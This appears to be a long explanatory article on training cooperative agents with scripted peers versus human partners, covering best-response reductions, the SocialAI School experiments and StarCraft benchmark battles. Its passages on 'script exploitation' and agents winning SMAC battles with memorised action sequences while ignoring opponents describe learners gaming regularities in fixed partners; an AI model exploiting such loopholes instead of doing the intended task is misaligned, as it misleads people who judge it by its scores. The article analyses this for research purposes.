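# Scripted peers and human partners in training social agents: what fixed partner behaviour leaves out

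## What a scripted peer is and what a human partner adds

Developers often use simulated partners first when they train artificial agents, such as household robots, game teammates and conversational assistants, to work with people. The simplest kind is a scripted peer, a partner or opponent that follows hand-written rules and does not learn. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator of homes that robots share with virtual people. A path planner picks each virtual person's route, and a recorded walking cycle loops until the figure reaches its next waypoint. A robot can practise around such a figure for as long as the computer runs, but how much it learns about people depends on how closely the figure's rules resemble human behaviour, and on how much of that behaviour fixed rules can capture.

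Most such agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent under training, the learner, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) describe the usual formal model, the Markov decision process, in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. The model assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time, and proofs that a learning method will find the best policy depend on that assumption. Q-learning, a classic method, continually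 updates an estimate of the long-run reward for every action in every state. With suitable settings, these estimates provably converge on the correct values if the learner keeps trying every action and the transition probabilities and rewards don't change.

### Three senses of "fixed"

A partner's behaviour can be fixed in three ways. A partner has fixed actions if nothing the learner does changes them. It has a fixed response if it reacts to the learner, but always in the same way, or with the same probabilities, in the same situation. It has a fixed program if its reactions change with experience but the rule for changing them does not.

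Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, built partners of all these sorts for a version of the card game The Mind. Two players hold cards numbered between 1 and 100 and must play them in ascending order without communicating, so the only signal is how long each player waits. One scripted partner has a 50% chance of playing each second, regardless of what the other player does. Another waits for a time proportional to the gap between the last card on the table and its own lowest card. It reacts to the human, who may have played that last card, but its tempo is fixed. A variant re-estimates the tempo after every card, giving a weight of 0.3 to the pace it has just observed and 0.7 to its earlier estimate. This variant adapts to the other player, but only by adjusting its tempo with a fixed formula.

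A partner can react to a learner without adapting to it. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, cooperates in the first round and then repeats whatever the other player did last. Its behaviour is thus contingent on the other player's last move. Yet Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class it as a stationary strategy, because the same past move brings the same reply in round 3 and in round 300. An adaptive partner changes how it responds as it gains experience of the learner.

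Researchers also train agents with partners that nobody scripted, and the same questions sort them.

| Partner | Do its actions depend on the learner's? | Do its responses shift with experience of the learner? | Does its rule change during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped or recorded actions | No | No | No |
| Reactive script | Yes | No | No |
| Script that re-estimates a quantity | Yes | Yes, by a set formula | No |
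| Frozen copy of human play | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Self-play | Yes | Only if the policy has a memory | Yes, whenever the learner's does |
| Partner population | Usually | Depends on the member | No, but the partner varies from game to game |
| Live person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers make a frozen copy of human play through behaviour cloning. They record people playing, train a model to predict a person's next action from the situation, and then stop training it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes doing this for Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen. The researchers observed that people learn during a game to work around an agent's habits, which the frozen copies could not do.

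In self-play, the partner is a copy of the learner, so it changes whenever the learner does and always follows the same policy. A partner population is a set of different artificial partners that the learner meets in turn. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines what each method maximises. Let S(π, ρ) be the expected total reward when policies π and ρ play together. Self-play looks for the π that maximises S(π, π), while training with a population looks for the π that maximises the average of S(π, ρ) over partners ρ drawn from the set. Training with a single scripted peer is the case where the set contains only one partner.

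### How two players become one

A short derivation shows what a learner can get from such a peer. Suppose that the learner and its partner act at the same moment. In state s the learner takes action a, the partner takes action b, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). Let p(b | s) be the partner's policy, the probability that it takes action b in state s, and let p stay the same throughout training. The learner cannot see b before it acts, so it faces the average over the partner's possible actions, weighted by how often the partner takes each one:

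P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b p(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

The same averaging turns the reward R(s, a, b) into R′(s, a) = Σ_b p(b | s) R(s, a, b). P′ and R′ depend only on states and the learner's own actions, and neither changes over time, so they define an ordinary one-player Markov decision process. Each step has the same transition probabilities and average reward as in the original game, so any policy earns the same expected total reward in both. The best policy for the one-player problem is therefore the one that earns the most against p, which game theorists call a best response to p. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives this as an exact result for any number of fixed players.

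Practitioners use the result directly. Carroll and colleagues put their frozen copy of human play in the game and treated its choices as part of the environment's dynamics. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) describes the other players' policies as "stationary noise" in the transitions. To the learner, a peer that steps aside at a doorway nine times in ten is equivalent to a door that opens nine times in ten.

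The result holds only for p. If people in the same states act by a different rule h, the learner meets transitions it never optimised for, and a policy that is perfect for p may be poor for h. The clearest case is script exploitation, where the learner earns reward from a regularity in the script that human partners would not show. Training is working correctly when this happens, because a best response exploits every dependable habit of the partner, including those the programmer put in by accident.

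A learner can also become too cautious by training with a clumsy partner. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two players each pick one of three actions and share the payoff. They earn 10 if both pick the first, 6 if both pick the second and 4 if both pick the third. They lose 20 if one picks the first and the other the second, and any other mismatch earns 0. Against a partner that picks at random, the three actions earn on average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so the learner settles on the third. It will still pick that action, which earns at most 4, when later paired with someone willing to coordinate on the first for 10.

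### Partners with memory, and partners that learn

The formula assumed that the partner looks only at the current state. Many scripts also remember something, such as the learner's last move or whether a greeting has taken place. Garrido-Merchán shows that the reduction still works if the memory m has finitely many possible values. The learner's problem then has states (s, m) instead of s, and one-player methods work as before. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) contains a related lemma that if the partner remembers only a limited number of past moves, some best response depends only on those moves. If the learner cannot see m, the problem becomes partially observable. The learner then has to infer m from what the partner has done so far, and generally needs its own memory to do so.

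Tit-for-tat is an example of a scripted peer in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Tit-for-tat repeats the learner's last move, so the learner faces a problem with two states. Garrido-Merchán solves it for a discount factor of 0.6, meaning each round counts for 0.6 times as much as the round before. The best response is to alternate, defecting when the opponent is about to cooperate and then cooperating once so that it cooperates again. If the opponent starts by cooperating, alternating is worth 7.81, against 7.5 for steady cooperation. Above a discount factor of two-thirds, steady cooperation is worth more. The same fixed peer can therefore train a learner to defect every other round or to cooperate steadily, depending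 on the discount factor in the learner's objective.

If the partner learns during training, its policy needs a time index, p_t(b | s), and P′ and R′ also depend on time. The best response changes as the partner changes, and the convergence proof for Q-learning no longer applies. Garrido-Merchán lists three remedies: let the part of the system that evaluates actions during training see what every player did, model the other players and treat the model's parameters as part of the state, or give up on convergence and accept a bound on regret, the reward lost compared with the best alternative in hindsight. Scripted peers require none of these remedies, an advantage that is probably one reason they are so common.

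### Ten rounds with two partners

A small game illustrates what an agent doesn't learn from a peer with fixed actions. In each of ten rounds, two players choose A or B at the same time. They earn 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ.

If the scripted peer always plays A, the learner does best by playing A in all ten rounds, for a total of 10. Each time it plays B, it loses a point and the peer's behaviour stays the same. If the partner instead starts with A and then copies the learner's previous move, always playing A still earns 10. Always playing B earns 0 in the first round, while the partner is still playing A, and 2 in each of the next nine, for a total of 18. The learner gives up one point in the first round to lead the partner to the better option.

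Training with the always-A peer would not reveal this, however long it lasted. Leading has no value with that peer, so the learner has no reason to learn it, and its score of 10 out of a possible 10 looks like complete success. But the copying partner is also a script, which follows the two-state tit-for-tat rule. The always-A peer lacks contingent behaviour, and a programmer can add that in one line.

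A learner trained with the copying partner can overfit to a partner who follows. If it settles on "always B", it earns 0 over ten rounds with the always-A peer. A more careful policy plays B twice and then checks the partner's move in round 2. If the partner has switched to B, the policy stays on B, and otherwise it returns to A.

| Learner's policy | With the always-A peer | With the copying partner |
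|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 10 |
| Always B | 0 | 18 |
| Try B twice, then decide | 8 | 18 |

The careful policy is not a best response to the always-A peer, so training with that peer alone would remove it. Training with the copying partner alone would give the learner no reason to prefer the careful policy to "always B". The careful policy is worth learning only if the learner meets both partners and cannot tell in advance which one it has. If the two are equally likely, the careful policy averages 13, and it beats "always A" whenever more than one partner in five is a copier.

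Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, analysed a richer version of the problem. Their team starts on a joint payoff of 25 per round, and the best possible is 40. If the teammate never changes its action, the agent should keep its own action too. If the teammate always picks the best reply to the agent's last move, the agent can lead it to 40, either in one jump, with payoffs of 25, 0, 40 and then 40 each round, or in stages, with payoffs of 25, 10, 33 and then 40 each round. The gradual route is better because it loses 52 points in total compared with earning 40 in every round, while the jump loses 55. Stone and colleagues add in a footnote that a game may end before such losses are recovered, in which case the state has to include the number of rounds left. In the game of As and Bs, leading breaks even over two rounds and gives a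 higher total from the third.

### What people do that the two partners do not

People mostly fall somewhere between the always-A peer, which never follows, and the copying partner, which always does. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) define a person's adaptability as the probability α that, after disagreeing with a robot about how to do a task, the person switches to the robot's way at the next step. An α of 0 gives the always-A peer, and an α of 1 gives something very like the copying partner. If a partner in the ten-round game gives way with probability α after each mismatch, "always B" does better on average than "always A" once α passes about 0.17. A learner would need to estimate α for each person it works with, and it gets no practice at this if its training partner always has the same α.

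Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their approach online, with a task in which a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. When the robot could only act, by rotating the table its own way, 60 per cent of participants adopted the better strategy. When it could also give spoken commands, all of them did. In the pilot studies, several participants wanted to impose their own preference, and people whose robot never gave way lost trust in it and hesitated to work with it again. A payoff table would not capture these reactions. Insisting on B has no consequences in the ten-round game, but it may lead a real robot's partner to stop working with it.

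People also improve with practice. Yang and colleagues had 150 people play The Mind with the rule-based partners. Among those whose partners adjusted their tempo, they compared errors in the first and last thirds of each player's cards. People's error rate fell from 18.8 to 12.6 per cent with one type of partner, and from 14.6 to 10.7 per cent with a second type that also treated silence as evidence about the other player's hand. The partners' own error rates moved by less than 1.5 percentage points, so people did most of the adapting. The error rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 went from 9.5 to 9.4 per cent with the first type and from 10.0 to 7.2 per cent with the second, which Yang and colleagues read as limited adaptation. The first result supports that reading, but the second is less clear, because the drop is as large in proportion as the human one and the model played only ten games with each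 type of partner, while people played thirty.

How people play also depends on whether their partner is a person or a machine. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which people chatted before each round with either another person or an AI system. With a human partner, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, used by an estimated 40 per cent. With the AI partner, tit-for-tat disappeared and the most common strategy was to always cooperate, also at 40 per cent, compared with 15 per cent with a human partner. A model built from recordings of people playing with each other could therefore mispredict how someone treats a machine, even if it perfectly copied how that person treats a human teammate.

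Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) make the point more generally in *The SocialAI School*. A flat surface gives an agent the chance to walk on it, while another person gives it the chance of getting help. Whether the help comes may depend on politeness and on the person's changing mood, intentions and knowledge. A script can imitate some of this with hidden variables, which the mathematics allows, but a programmer has to think of each variable beforehand.

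### Why researchers script partners anyway

In experiments, the main reason to use a scripted partner is control. Yang and colleagues chose not to pair people with each other because, if two unknown strategies change at once, it is hard to tell who is adapting to whom. Using a partner with a known strategy avoids this problem. It also lets researchers give people and models the same test, with the same hands of cards and the same partner. However, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment cannot show what strategies two people would work out together.

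Puig and colleagues give practical reasons for training robots with simulated people. Using live participants raises safety risks, is expensive and hard to scale, and makes a standard benchmark difficult to run. An untrained robot makes its worst mistakes early, and in simulation those mistakes can't injure anyone. Their tests with simulated people also gave some indication of how different robot policies would rank when real people controlled the virtual body.

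Simulated play can be produced much faster than human play can be collected. For each Overcooked kitchen, Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between pairs of people, or some 18,000 time steps. Zhang and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated kitchens in parallel on a single graphics processor, at about 30,000 frames a second. If one frame counts as one time step, the simulator produces 18,000 steps in 0.6 seconds. This comparison slightly favours the simulator, because people could have supplied more steps than the team chose to collect. More realistic simulation is also slower. Puig and colleagues simulated a jointed human figure and a robot in a furnished home, and reached about 1,190 frames a second across 16 simultaneous environments, which is still more than any team could pay people to produce.

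Kovač and colleagues argue that people differ in kind from objects, but they still simulate people with scripts because a small scene with a known script isolates one social skill at a time. They call this a promising first step towards socially proficient agents and do not present it as a substitute for people.

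## The SocialAI School: learning social skills from a scripted peer

The SocialAI School is a set of simulated rooms that Kovač and colleagues use to study social skills one at a time. They took the tasks from developmental psychology, mainly Michael Tomasello's work on how infants come to share attention and goals with adults, and Jerome Bruner's work on how adults structure what children learn. Almost every room contains a scripted peer whose help the learner needs, so the experiments show fairly directly what an agent learns from such a peer and where its learning stops. A preprint appeared in 2023 and a journal version in 2024.

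### A room, an apple and a peer

The learner moves around a grid room and earns a reward for eating an apple. In most tasks, it must use the right object to get the apple, for example by opening a box, pulling a lever or pushing a marble into a machine that produces apples. The room usually holds two objects of the same kind. Using the wrong one locks both, so the learner cannot try one and then the other. An episode lasts at most 80 steps, and the reward shrinks with each step.

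At each step the learner sees the 7 × 7 block of cells in front of it and a record of everything the peer has said. It can turn, move forward, use an object or do nothing. It can also speak by combining one of four templates with one of 16 words or phrases. Of the 64 possible sentences, the one that matters is "Help, please", and most of the others, such as "Help the window", have no use.

The peer knows which object gives access to the apple. In the simplest version, it gives its cue straight away. In other versions, it turns towards the learner and waits for the learner to look back, say "Help, please", or do both at the same time. As its cue, the peer may walk to a spot where its aim is unambiguous and point, name the colour of the right object, or say "Cold", "Medium", "Warm" or "Hot" at every step, depending on how close the learner is. In some rooms, it demonstrates what to do or fetches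 the apple itself.

All of this behaviour is contingent on where the learner looks, what it says and where it stands. But the peer does not adapt to the learner, because it waits for the same greeting and gives the same cue whether the learner has succeeded a thousand times or never. It remembers essentially only whether the greeting has happened and which object is the right one, so to the learner it is like a responsive object in the room. The difficulty for the learner is discovering that the peer can provide information, how to trigger it and what to do with it.

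### Pointing and spoken cues

Tomasello stresses that a pointing gesture has no fixed meaning. If two people are looking for a ball and one points at a cupboard, the other has to work out that the ball may be inside. A learner that understood pointing in this sense should be able to follow the gesture to a kind of object that nobody has pointed at before.

Kovač and colleagues trained agents on five problems involving boxes, switches, levers, marbles and apple machines. Each room held two objects and a peer that pointed to the correct object after eye contact. The agents also practised opening a door in a room with one door and no peer. The test combined the two skills in a room with two doors and a peer that pointed to one of them. The team trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, and repeated the training eight times from different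 random starting points. On average, the agents succeeded in 95.2 per cent of episodes on the training problems and 45.2 per cent in the test, roughly what they would get by choosing a door at random.

The change of object explains this result better than the peer's script does. The peer waited for the same eye contact and pointed in the same way in the test as in training, so the agents already knew its behaviour well. But during training, doors appeared only in rooms without a peer, where the best policy was to walk up to the door and open it. An agent that kept this habit would head for one of the two doors and be right half the time. Training rewarded the general rule "use whatever the peer points at" no more than a set of narrower rules about boxes, levers and so on. Training with a person who pointed in the same five problems would not have favoured the general rule either.

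Spoken cues gave the same pattern. Kovač and colleagues report training success rates of 95.9 per cent when the peer named a colour and 71.4 per cent when it said "Hot" or "Cold". The second figure is low because two of the eight runs fell to zero, so the other six averaged about 95 per cent. With either kind of cue, the agents failed when they had to apply it to doors.

### Joint attention and imitation

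Tomasello defines joint attention as two people attending to the same thing, each aware that they are sharing attention to it. The agents in the pointing experiment could assume this awareness, because every cue was meant for them. For a stricter test, Kovač and colleagues had the peer name a colour before the greeting as well as after it. The early colour was random, so it was correct half the time. The agents never learned to disregard it, and the team suspects that a false cue that is right so often is too misleading.

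Even a success would have been hard to interpret, because an agent could pass without any idea of what the peer is aware of, simply by ignoring every colour it hears before eye contact. This rule works because the scripted peer never gives a false cue after eye contact or a reliable one before it, whereas a person might do either.

The imitation experiment is more informative about what agents learn from a peer. The peer showed how to use the only object in the room, ate the apple and then put everything back. The learner had to use the object in the same way, and the wrong action locked it. During training the learner also received a bonus for seeing varied things, and the team tried three bonus strengths. With the strongest bonus, the agent greeted the peer reliably but seldom got the apple. With the weakest, it ignored the peer and still solved the training problems perfectly, because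 it had found out for itself which action each object needed. All three versions failed when a door appeared for the first time.

The demonstrations were redundant in training because the same five objects recurred and always worked the same way. A live demonstrator would have been equally redundant. To give the learner a reason to watch, the designers would have had to vary how the objects worked from episode to episode.

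In another task, however, the learner earned its reward only if it ate the apple while the peer could not see it. An agent with normal vision did better than one to which the peer was invisible, though not as well as an agent alone in the room, so it must have made some use of the peer's position and gaze. Unlike in the imitation task, an agent could not get a perfect score without taking the peer into account.

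### Swapping roles

People who have played one part in a shared activity often know something about the other part. In an experiment that Kovač and colleagues recreated, children and apes learned one role in a two-player task and then switched to the other. Children who had practised the first role mastered the second faster than children who had not, but the apes showed no such benefit.

In the simulated version, a fence divides the room. The player in role A pushes a marble to the right-hand side, and the player in role B pushes it into a machine that produces an apple for each of them. One group of agents trained in role B with a scripted peer in role A. A comparison group trained alone, with the marble already on the right-hand side, so it learned how marbles and machines work but nothing about a partner. Both groups then had to learn role A.

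Practice with the peer didn't help. The agents that had trained alone learned role A slightly faster, probably because role A and the solo task both begin with a push, while role B begins with waiting for the peer. In a second experiment, both groups also trained in both roles of six other two-player problems. The difference between the groups disappeared, but experience of role B still didn't help agents learn role A faster.

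An earlier version of the tool gave a similar result. *SocialAI* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which one player leaves the room by one of two locked doors and the other, the helper, presses the switch that unlocks it. Agents learned the leaver's role almost perfectly in under two million steps. When they played the helper without further training, they succeeded at most 15 per cent of the time. They behaved as if they were still trying to leave, and pressed the correct switch only by accident.

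A learner has little reason to find out what its partner's job is if the partner always does it. In role B, the agent does best by waiting for the marble and pushing it, however the marble got there. If the partner sometimes fumbled the marble or stopped halfway, the agent would benefit from understanding what the partner was trying to do. Human partners do fumble, so a person might have taught the agents something here that the script did not. But a programmer could also write a script that fumbles, and the experiments included neither a human partner nor a fumbling script. The comparison with children is also a problem, because the children already had plenty of experience of sharing tasks with people, while the agents had only their training.

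### Formats and scaffolding

Bruner used the word "format" for a routine that gives a social exchange a stable structure. His best-known example is peek-a-boo. Its deep structure is that something disappears and then comes back. The surface varies, because an adult can hide a face or a toy, use a cloth or both hands, and change the length of the wait. A child who knows the routine can concentrate on the part that changes. In the SocialAI School, eye contact followed by "Help, please" and then a cue is a small format.

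Scaffolding is help that lets a child take part in a task before they can do it alone. Bruner developed the idea with David Wood and Gail Ross in a 1976 paper. *Permanent Scaffolding of Social Expertise* recounts how their tutors taught children aged three to five to build a pyramid from interlocking blocks. The tutors let each child set the pace as far as possible and fitted their help to what the child could already do. They caught the child's interest, simplified the task, pointed out its important features and regained the child's attention when it wandered. Kovač and colleagues describe the typical stages of this help. The adult first builds while the child looks on, then hands over blocks for the child to connect, later only makes suggestions, and finally just confirms that the child is right.

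The team's scaffolding experiment used the most demanding format in the School. In all six problems, the learner had to say "Help, please" during eye contact and then use "Hot" and "Cold" cues to find the right object. The agents were PPO learners with no exploration bonus. Some trained only on the full task. Others first trained on a mixture of versions that required eye contact, the spoken request, both or neither. A third group trained first on this mixture plus some rooms where the peer fetched the apple for them. Agents that started on a mixture moved to the full task alone once they reached a set success rate. Only these agents solved the full task, and those with the richer mixture solved it sooner. The team counts 18 environments in the smaller mixture and 36 in the larger one, although six problems with four kinds of greeting would make 24 and 48.

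The result probably occurs because the full task doesn't reward partial progress. The learner has to produce one sentence out of 64 while it happens to be in eye contact with the peer. Even then it gets only a "Cold" or a "Warm", which doesn't help until it has learned how to use those words. Meanwhile, it can get the apple half the time by picking an object at random. In the mixed training, some rooms reward each piece of the routine separately.

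There is another way past the same obstacle. Kovač and colleagues left the full task as it was and gave the learner a bonus each time it heard something, equal to

T · tanh( C / (N + 1)^M )

where N is the number of times the learner has already heard that utterance in the episode and T, C and M are constants. New words earn the most and repeated words earn less and less. Getting the peer to talk therefore pays off before the learner knows how to use what it hears. Agents with this bonus succeeded in 97.9 per cent of episodes, while agents without it never learned the greeting.

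### A caregiver and a schedule

The mixed training resembles scaffolding in that hard tasks become learnable through easier ones, but it differs in who decides what happens next and on what evidence. Wood (2021), in *The Why?*, argues that learners' later success depends on how contingent the tutoring was, meaning how closely the tutor's help followed the learner's performance. According to Wood, a tutor must not only know how to do the task but also see it from the learner's side, judge the timing, and hold back so that the learner has room to act.

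Wood's example is a pair of six-year-olds who have to decide whether they have 18 pence, given one ten-pence coin and some pennies. The boy counts the ten-pence coin as one and concludes that there isn't enough. The girl picks up the coin, says that it is ten, and counts on slowly from there, explaining that the others are pennies. On his next turn the boy gets it right, and the next day he can do similar tasks by himself. Nobody had asked the girl to teach, but she identified his mistake, slowed down where it occurred, and then let him try.

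No peer in the SocialAI School does anything like this. A peer that says "Cold" responds to the learner's position, but it can't detect that the learner doesn't know what "Cold" means. A schedule that the experimenter wrote beforehand, not the peer, determines when help is withdrawn. The schedule responds to the learner's progress only once, by removing the easy rooms when the success rate reaches the threshold. Until then, help doesn't fade but varies from episode to episode with the version of the task that the program happens to draw. *A scaffolding intervention to improve self-efficacy in source-based argumentative writing* distinguishes "hard" scaffolds, which a teacher plans in advance, from "soft" ones, which a teacher or peer provides as the situation requires. The SocialAI schedule is a hard scaffold, except for its single adjustment to the learner's success rate.

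A fixed program could also provide the soft kind, by tracking how often a learner responds correctly to each cue and reducing its help accordingly. Kovač and colleagues suggest choosing tasks according to how fast the learner is improving at them, and in 2021 they proposed peers that would be "more adaptive to the learner's behavior". A program that adjusts its help this way would still lack the girl's diagnosis. It would detect that the learner keeps failing, but it would identify the cause only if the programmer had foreseen that particular misunderstanding. The later cases with people in the training loop include human teachers who changed their feedback as an agent learned.

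### Did the scripted peer cause the failures?

To isolate each social ability, Kovač and colleagues used scripted peers, rather than human or trained ones, in both training and testing. But without a human condition, the experiments cannot separate the effect of the scripted peer from the effects of the neural network, the exploration method and the small set of tasks.

They do contain some indirect evidence, because the team sometimes turned a failure into a success without making any peer behave more like a human. Two of these cases come from the 2021 benchmark. In one, the learner must ask a guide which of four doors is right, but one of the two guides lies, so the learner must learn from a wizard which guide to trust. In the other, a thief demands all the learner's coins, and the learner must hand over exactly as many as the thief can see.

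| Task | Result at first | What the team changed | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Help, please" during eye contact, then "Hot" or "Cold" | Not solved | Added a bonus for hearing new words | 97.9% |
| The same task | Not solved | Trained on easier versions first | Solved |
| Coins and thief | 45% | Marked the coins that the thief could see | 81% |
| Lying guide, with exploration bonus | 12% | Removed the liar | Solved |

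The first two changes suggest that exploration was a problem. The other two made the social inference easier or removed it, which suggests that the agents could handle the rest of the task but not the reasoning about what someone else sees or intends. None of the four changes suggests that the fixed script was to blame, and the researchers did not blame it either. In 2021 they called for better network architectures, and in the 2023 preprint Kovač and colleagues suggested that their simple exploration bonuses might be responsible, though two more sophisticated methods had done worse in pilot tests.

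Variety among scripted peers was not enough either, since it cannot help a learner that never discovers that peers are useful. One task in the 2021 benchmark has twelve different peers, each of which gives directions only if the learner approaches it in a particular way, such as standing close or poking it. The agents found the right exit 25 per cent of the time, the rate for picking one of four doors at random, and did no better than an agent that could not see the peers.

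A proper test would be to train matched agents with either scripted partners or people, then evaluate each group with both kinds of partner. Nobody started with this test because it would take too much of the human partners' time. Kovač and colleagues trained each agent for 30 million steps in the 2021 benchmark and repeated every run 16 times. At one step a second, a human partner would have to play without a break for 347 days to complete a single run.

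A simpler experiment would keep the scripted training and replace the peer with people only when testing the successful agents. A learner that follows 95 per cent of the script's pointing gestures has only ever seen a peer that walks to the ideal spot and points straight along a row or column. People point from where they are standing, often before anyone has looked at them, and sometimes at the wrong thing. The published experiments don't show whether the learner would do as well with people, the question on which the fixed peer matters most.

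### Language models on similar tasks

Kovač and colleagues also tested language models, which had already learned from human writing. They turned the rooms into text and had a peer name the colour of one of two boxes. The models received five worked examples and no training in the rooms. A 2023 version of GPT-4 got the apple in 75 per cent of the tests. When the examples involved objects other than coloured pairs of boxes, its success rate fell to 55 per cent, and the team concluded that it was choosing at random.

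Each figure comes from 20 rooms, so the scores were 15 and 11 out of 20. A model picking boxes at random would score 15 or more only about 2 per cent of the time, so the first result is fairly convincing. The drop from 15 to 11 could easily be chance. The model also had to answer within three tokens (word fragments), which left no space to reason before acting. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

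Tests from 2026 cover related abilities, though none repeats the SocialAI tasks. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in form, since it is also a grid world. Language-model agents do jobs in a set of rooms while hidden impostors, also language models, sabotage them. The agents cannot talk and have to identify the impostors from their behaviour. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, completed half its jobs unaided and all of them when a route planner suggested each move. Even with the planner, the six models in the main contest correctly identified impostors in 29.9 per cent of their votes on average, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. No peer followed a script, yet the models still failed to read the behaviour of others, which is one more reason not to blame the SocialAI failures on scripts alone. However, the test covered only freely downloadable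 models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

*Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take images as input. It gave them pictures of people and asked where someone was looking, or whether two people were looking at each other or sharing attention. General-purpose models came close to specialised systems on the questions about pairs of people but were far behind at locating the exact target of a gaze. Judging from a photograph whether two other people share attention is easier in one respect than the SocialAI task, where the agent had to work out whether a cue was meant for itself.

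The most direct successor to the SocialAI School's work is on pointing. In *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed models first-person views of a hand pointing at something and asked questions such as what "this" is for. People answered 95.9 per cent correctly, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 62.7 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant 59.3 per cent. Guessing would score about 30 per cent. The models tended to choose whatever was near the hand or visually striking instead of following the line of the finger.

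The team then gave smaller models extra training on artificial gestures. A program placed a virtual arm in a home simulated with Puig and colleagues' software and rotated the arm until the index finger pointed at a chosen object, varying the camera angle slightly at random. Li and colleagues tested the models on new simulated images and on pictures from eight volunteers who wore camera glasses and pointed at things in shops, homes and streets. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved from 58.3 to 81.4 per cent on the simulated images and from 58.1 to 72.0 per cent on the real ones. Training on artificial gestures therefore helped the model interpret real pointing, but the gain on real images was only about 60 per cent of the gain on simulated ones.

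## StarCraft battles: winning without looking at the opponent

In Kovač and colleagues' imitation task, agents solved the training problems perfectly while ignoring the peer. Something similar happened on a larger scale in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a widely used test of how well agents learn to work as a team. The scripted figures in SMAC are opponents, and on several maps agents learned to beat them with almost no information about the opponents' positions or actions.

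### The battles

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses only the combat from StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game about building and commanding armies. Two small armies fight on a map, and the learning side wins if it destroys the other within a time limit. Each unit on the learning side is controlled by a separate agent. The agent sees the health, type and relative position of units up to nine map units away, and can attack enemies up to six away. At each step it moves, stops or attacks a particular enemy. The team shares a reward for damage, kills and victory.

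The 14 maps require different tactics. Three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, can beat five Zealots, which fight up close, only by "kiting" them. The Stalkers run away so that the Zealots chase them, and turn to shoot when there is room. Six Zealots facing 24 Zerglings have to block a narrow passage so that the Zerglings cannot surround them. Focus fire, in which several units attack the same enemy until it dies, helps on almost every map.

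Samvelyan and colleagues used the game's hand-written AI, set to "very difficult", as the enemy. They asked other researchers not to change the maps or the difficulty, to keep results comparable. As a result, agents trained against the same opponent and from the same starting positions as in the test.

### One order per map

Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) built *SMAClite*, a lighter copy of SMAC that runs without StarCraft II, so they had to work out how the enemy behaved. The enemy's behaviour looked too simple for a "very difficult" opponent. To test this, they chose three maps, had the agents act at random, and fixed the random seed so that only a change in the enemy could alter the outcome. When they switched between difficulty levels, the enemy units behaved identically and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. Removing the built-in AI from the game made no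 difference either.

Michalski and colleagues concluded that the AI never gives the enemy units any orders. Instead, a short script in each map file gives them a single order to "attack-move" towards a point, usually where the learning side starts. They march there, attack anything they meet on the way and then stand guard. Samvelyan and colleagues had written that the difficulty setting "does significantly impact" how the enemy controls its units, though the wording suggests that they left out a "not".

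The enemy still reacts to its opponent, since its units fight whoever comes near. But it has no plan beyond the single order, and its responses don't change with experience.

### Hiding the battlefield

An open-loop policy sees only the time step and plays back a sequence of actions, while a closed-loop policy uses what it observes. A short argument shows when the first kind is enough. Suppose that the enemy follows a fixed rule and that the game has no randomness. The next state then depends only on the current state and the learning team's actions:

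s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)

The function F includes the enemy's response. If every battle starts in the same state s_0, the team's first actions determine s_1, its second actions determine s_2, and so on. The team's sequence of actions therefore determines the whole battle, so some sequence is best, and the team can follow it without observing anything. This is true however sensitively the enemy reacts, because the same actions always provoke the same reactions.

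StarCraft II has some randomness. For example, Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) point out in *JaxMARL* that it processes units' actions in a random order. It therefore takes an experiment to find out whether a memorised list of actions can win, and Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) ran one in *SMACv2*. They used two standard training methods: QMIX, which extends Q-learning to teams, and MAPPO, a team version of PPO. They trained one set of agents with the usual observations plus the time step, and a second set from scratch on the same maps with only the time step and the unit's identity number. They repeated the training from three random starting points and compared win rates. For QMIX, they trained the second set only on maps that MAPPO's second set had not completely solved.

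Testing whether agents need some information requires training new agents without it. Removing it from agents that had learned with full observations would show only that they used it.

| Map | Result with observations hidden |
|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane (equal armies) | No different from full observations, using MAPPO |
| 8 Marines against 9; 27 Marines against 30 | Clearly worse, but still high win rates |
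| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | MAPPO learned nothing; QMIX did well |
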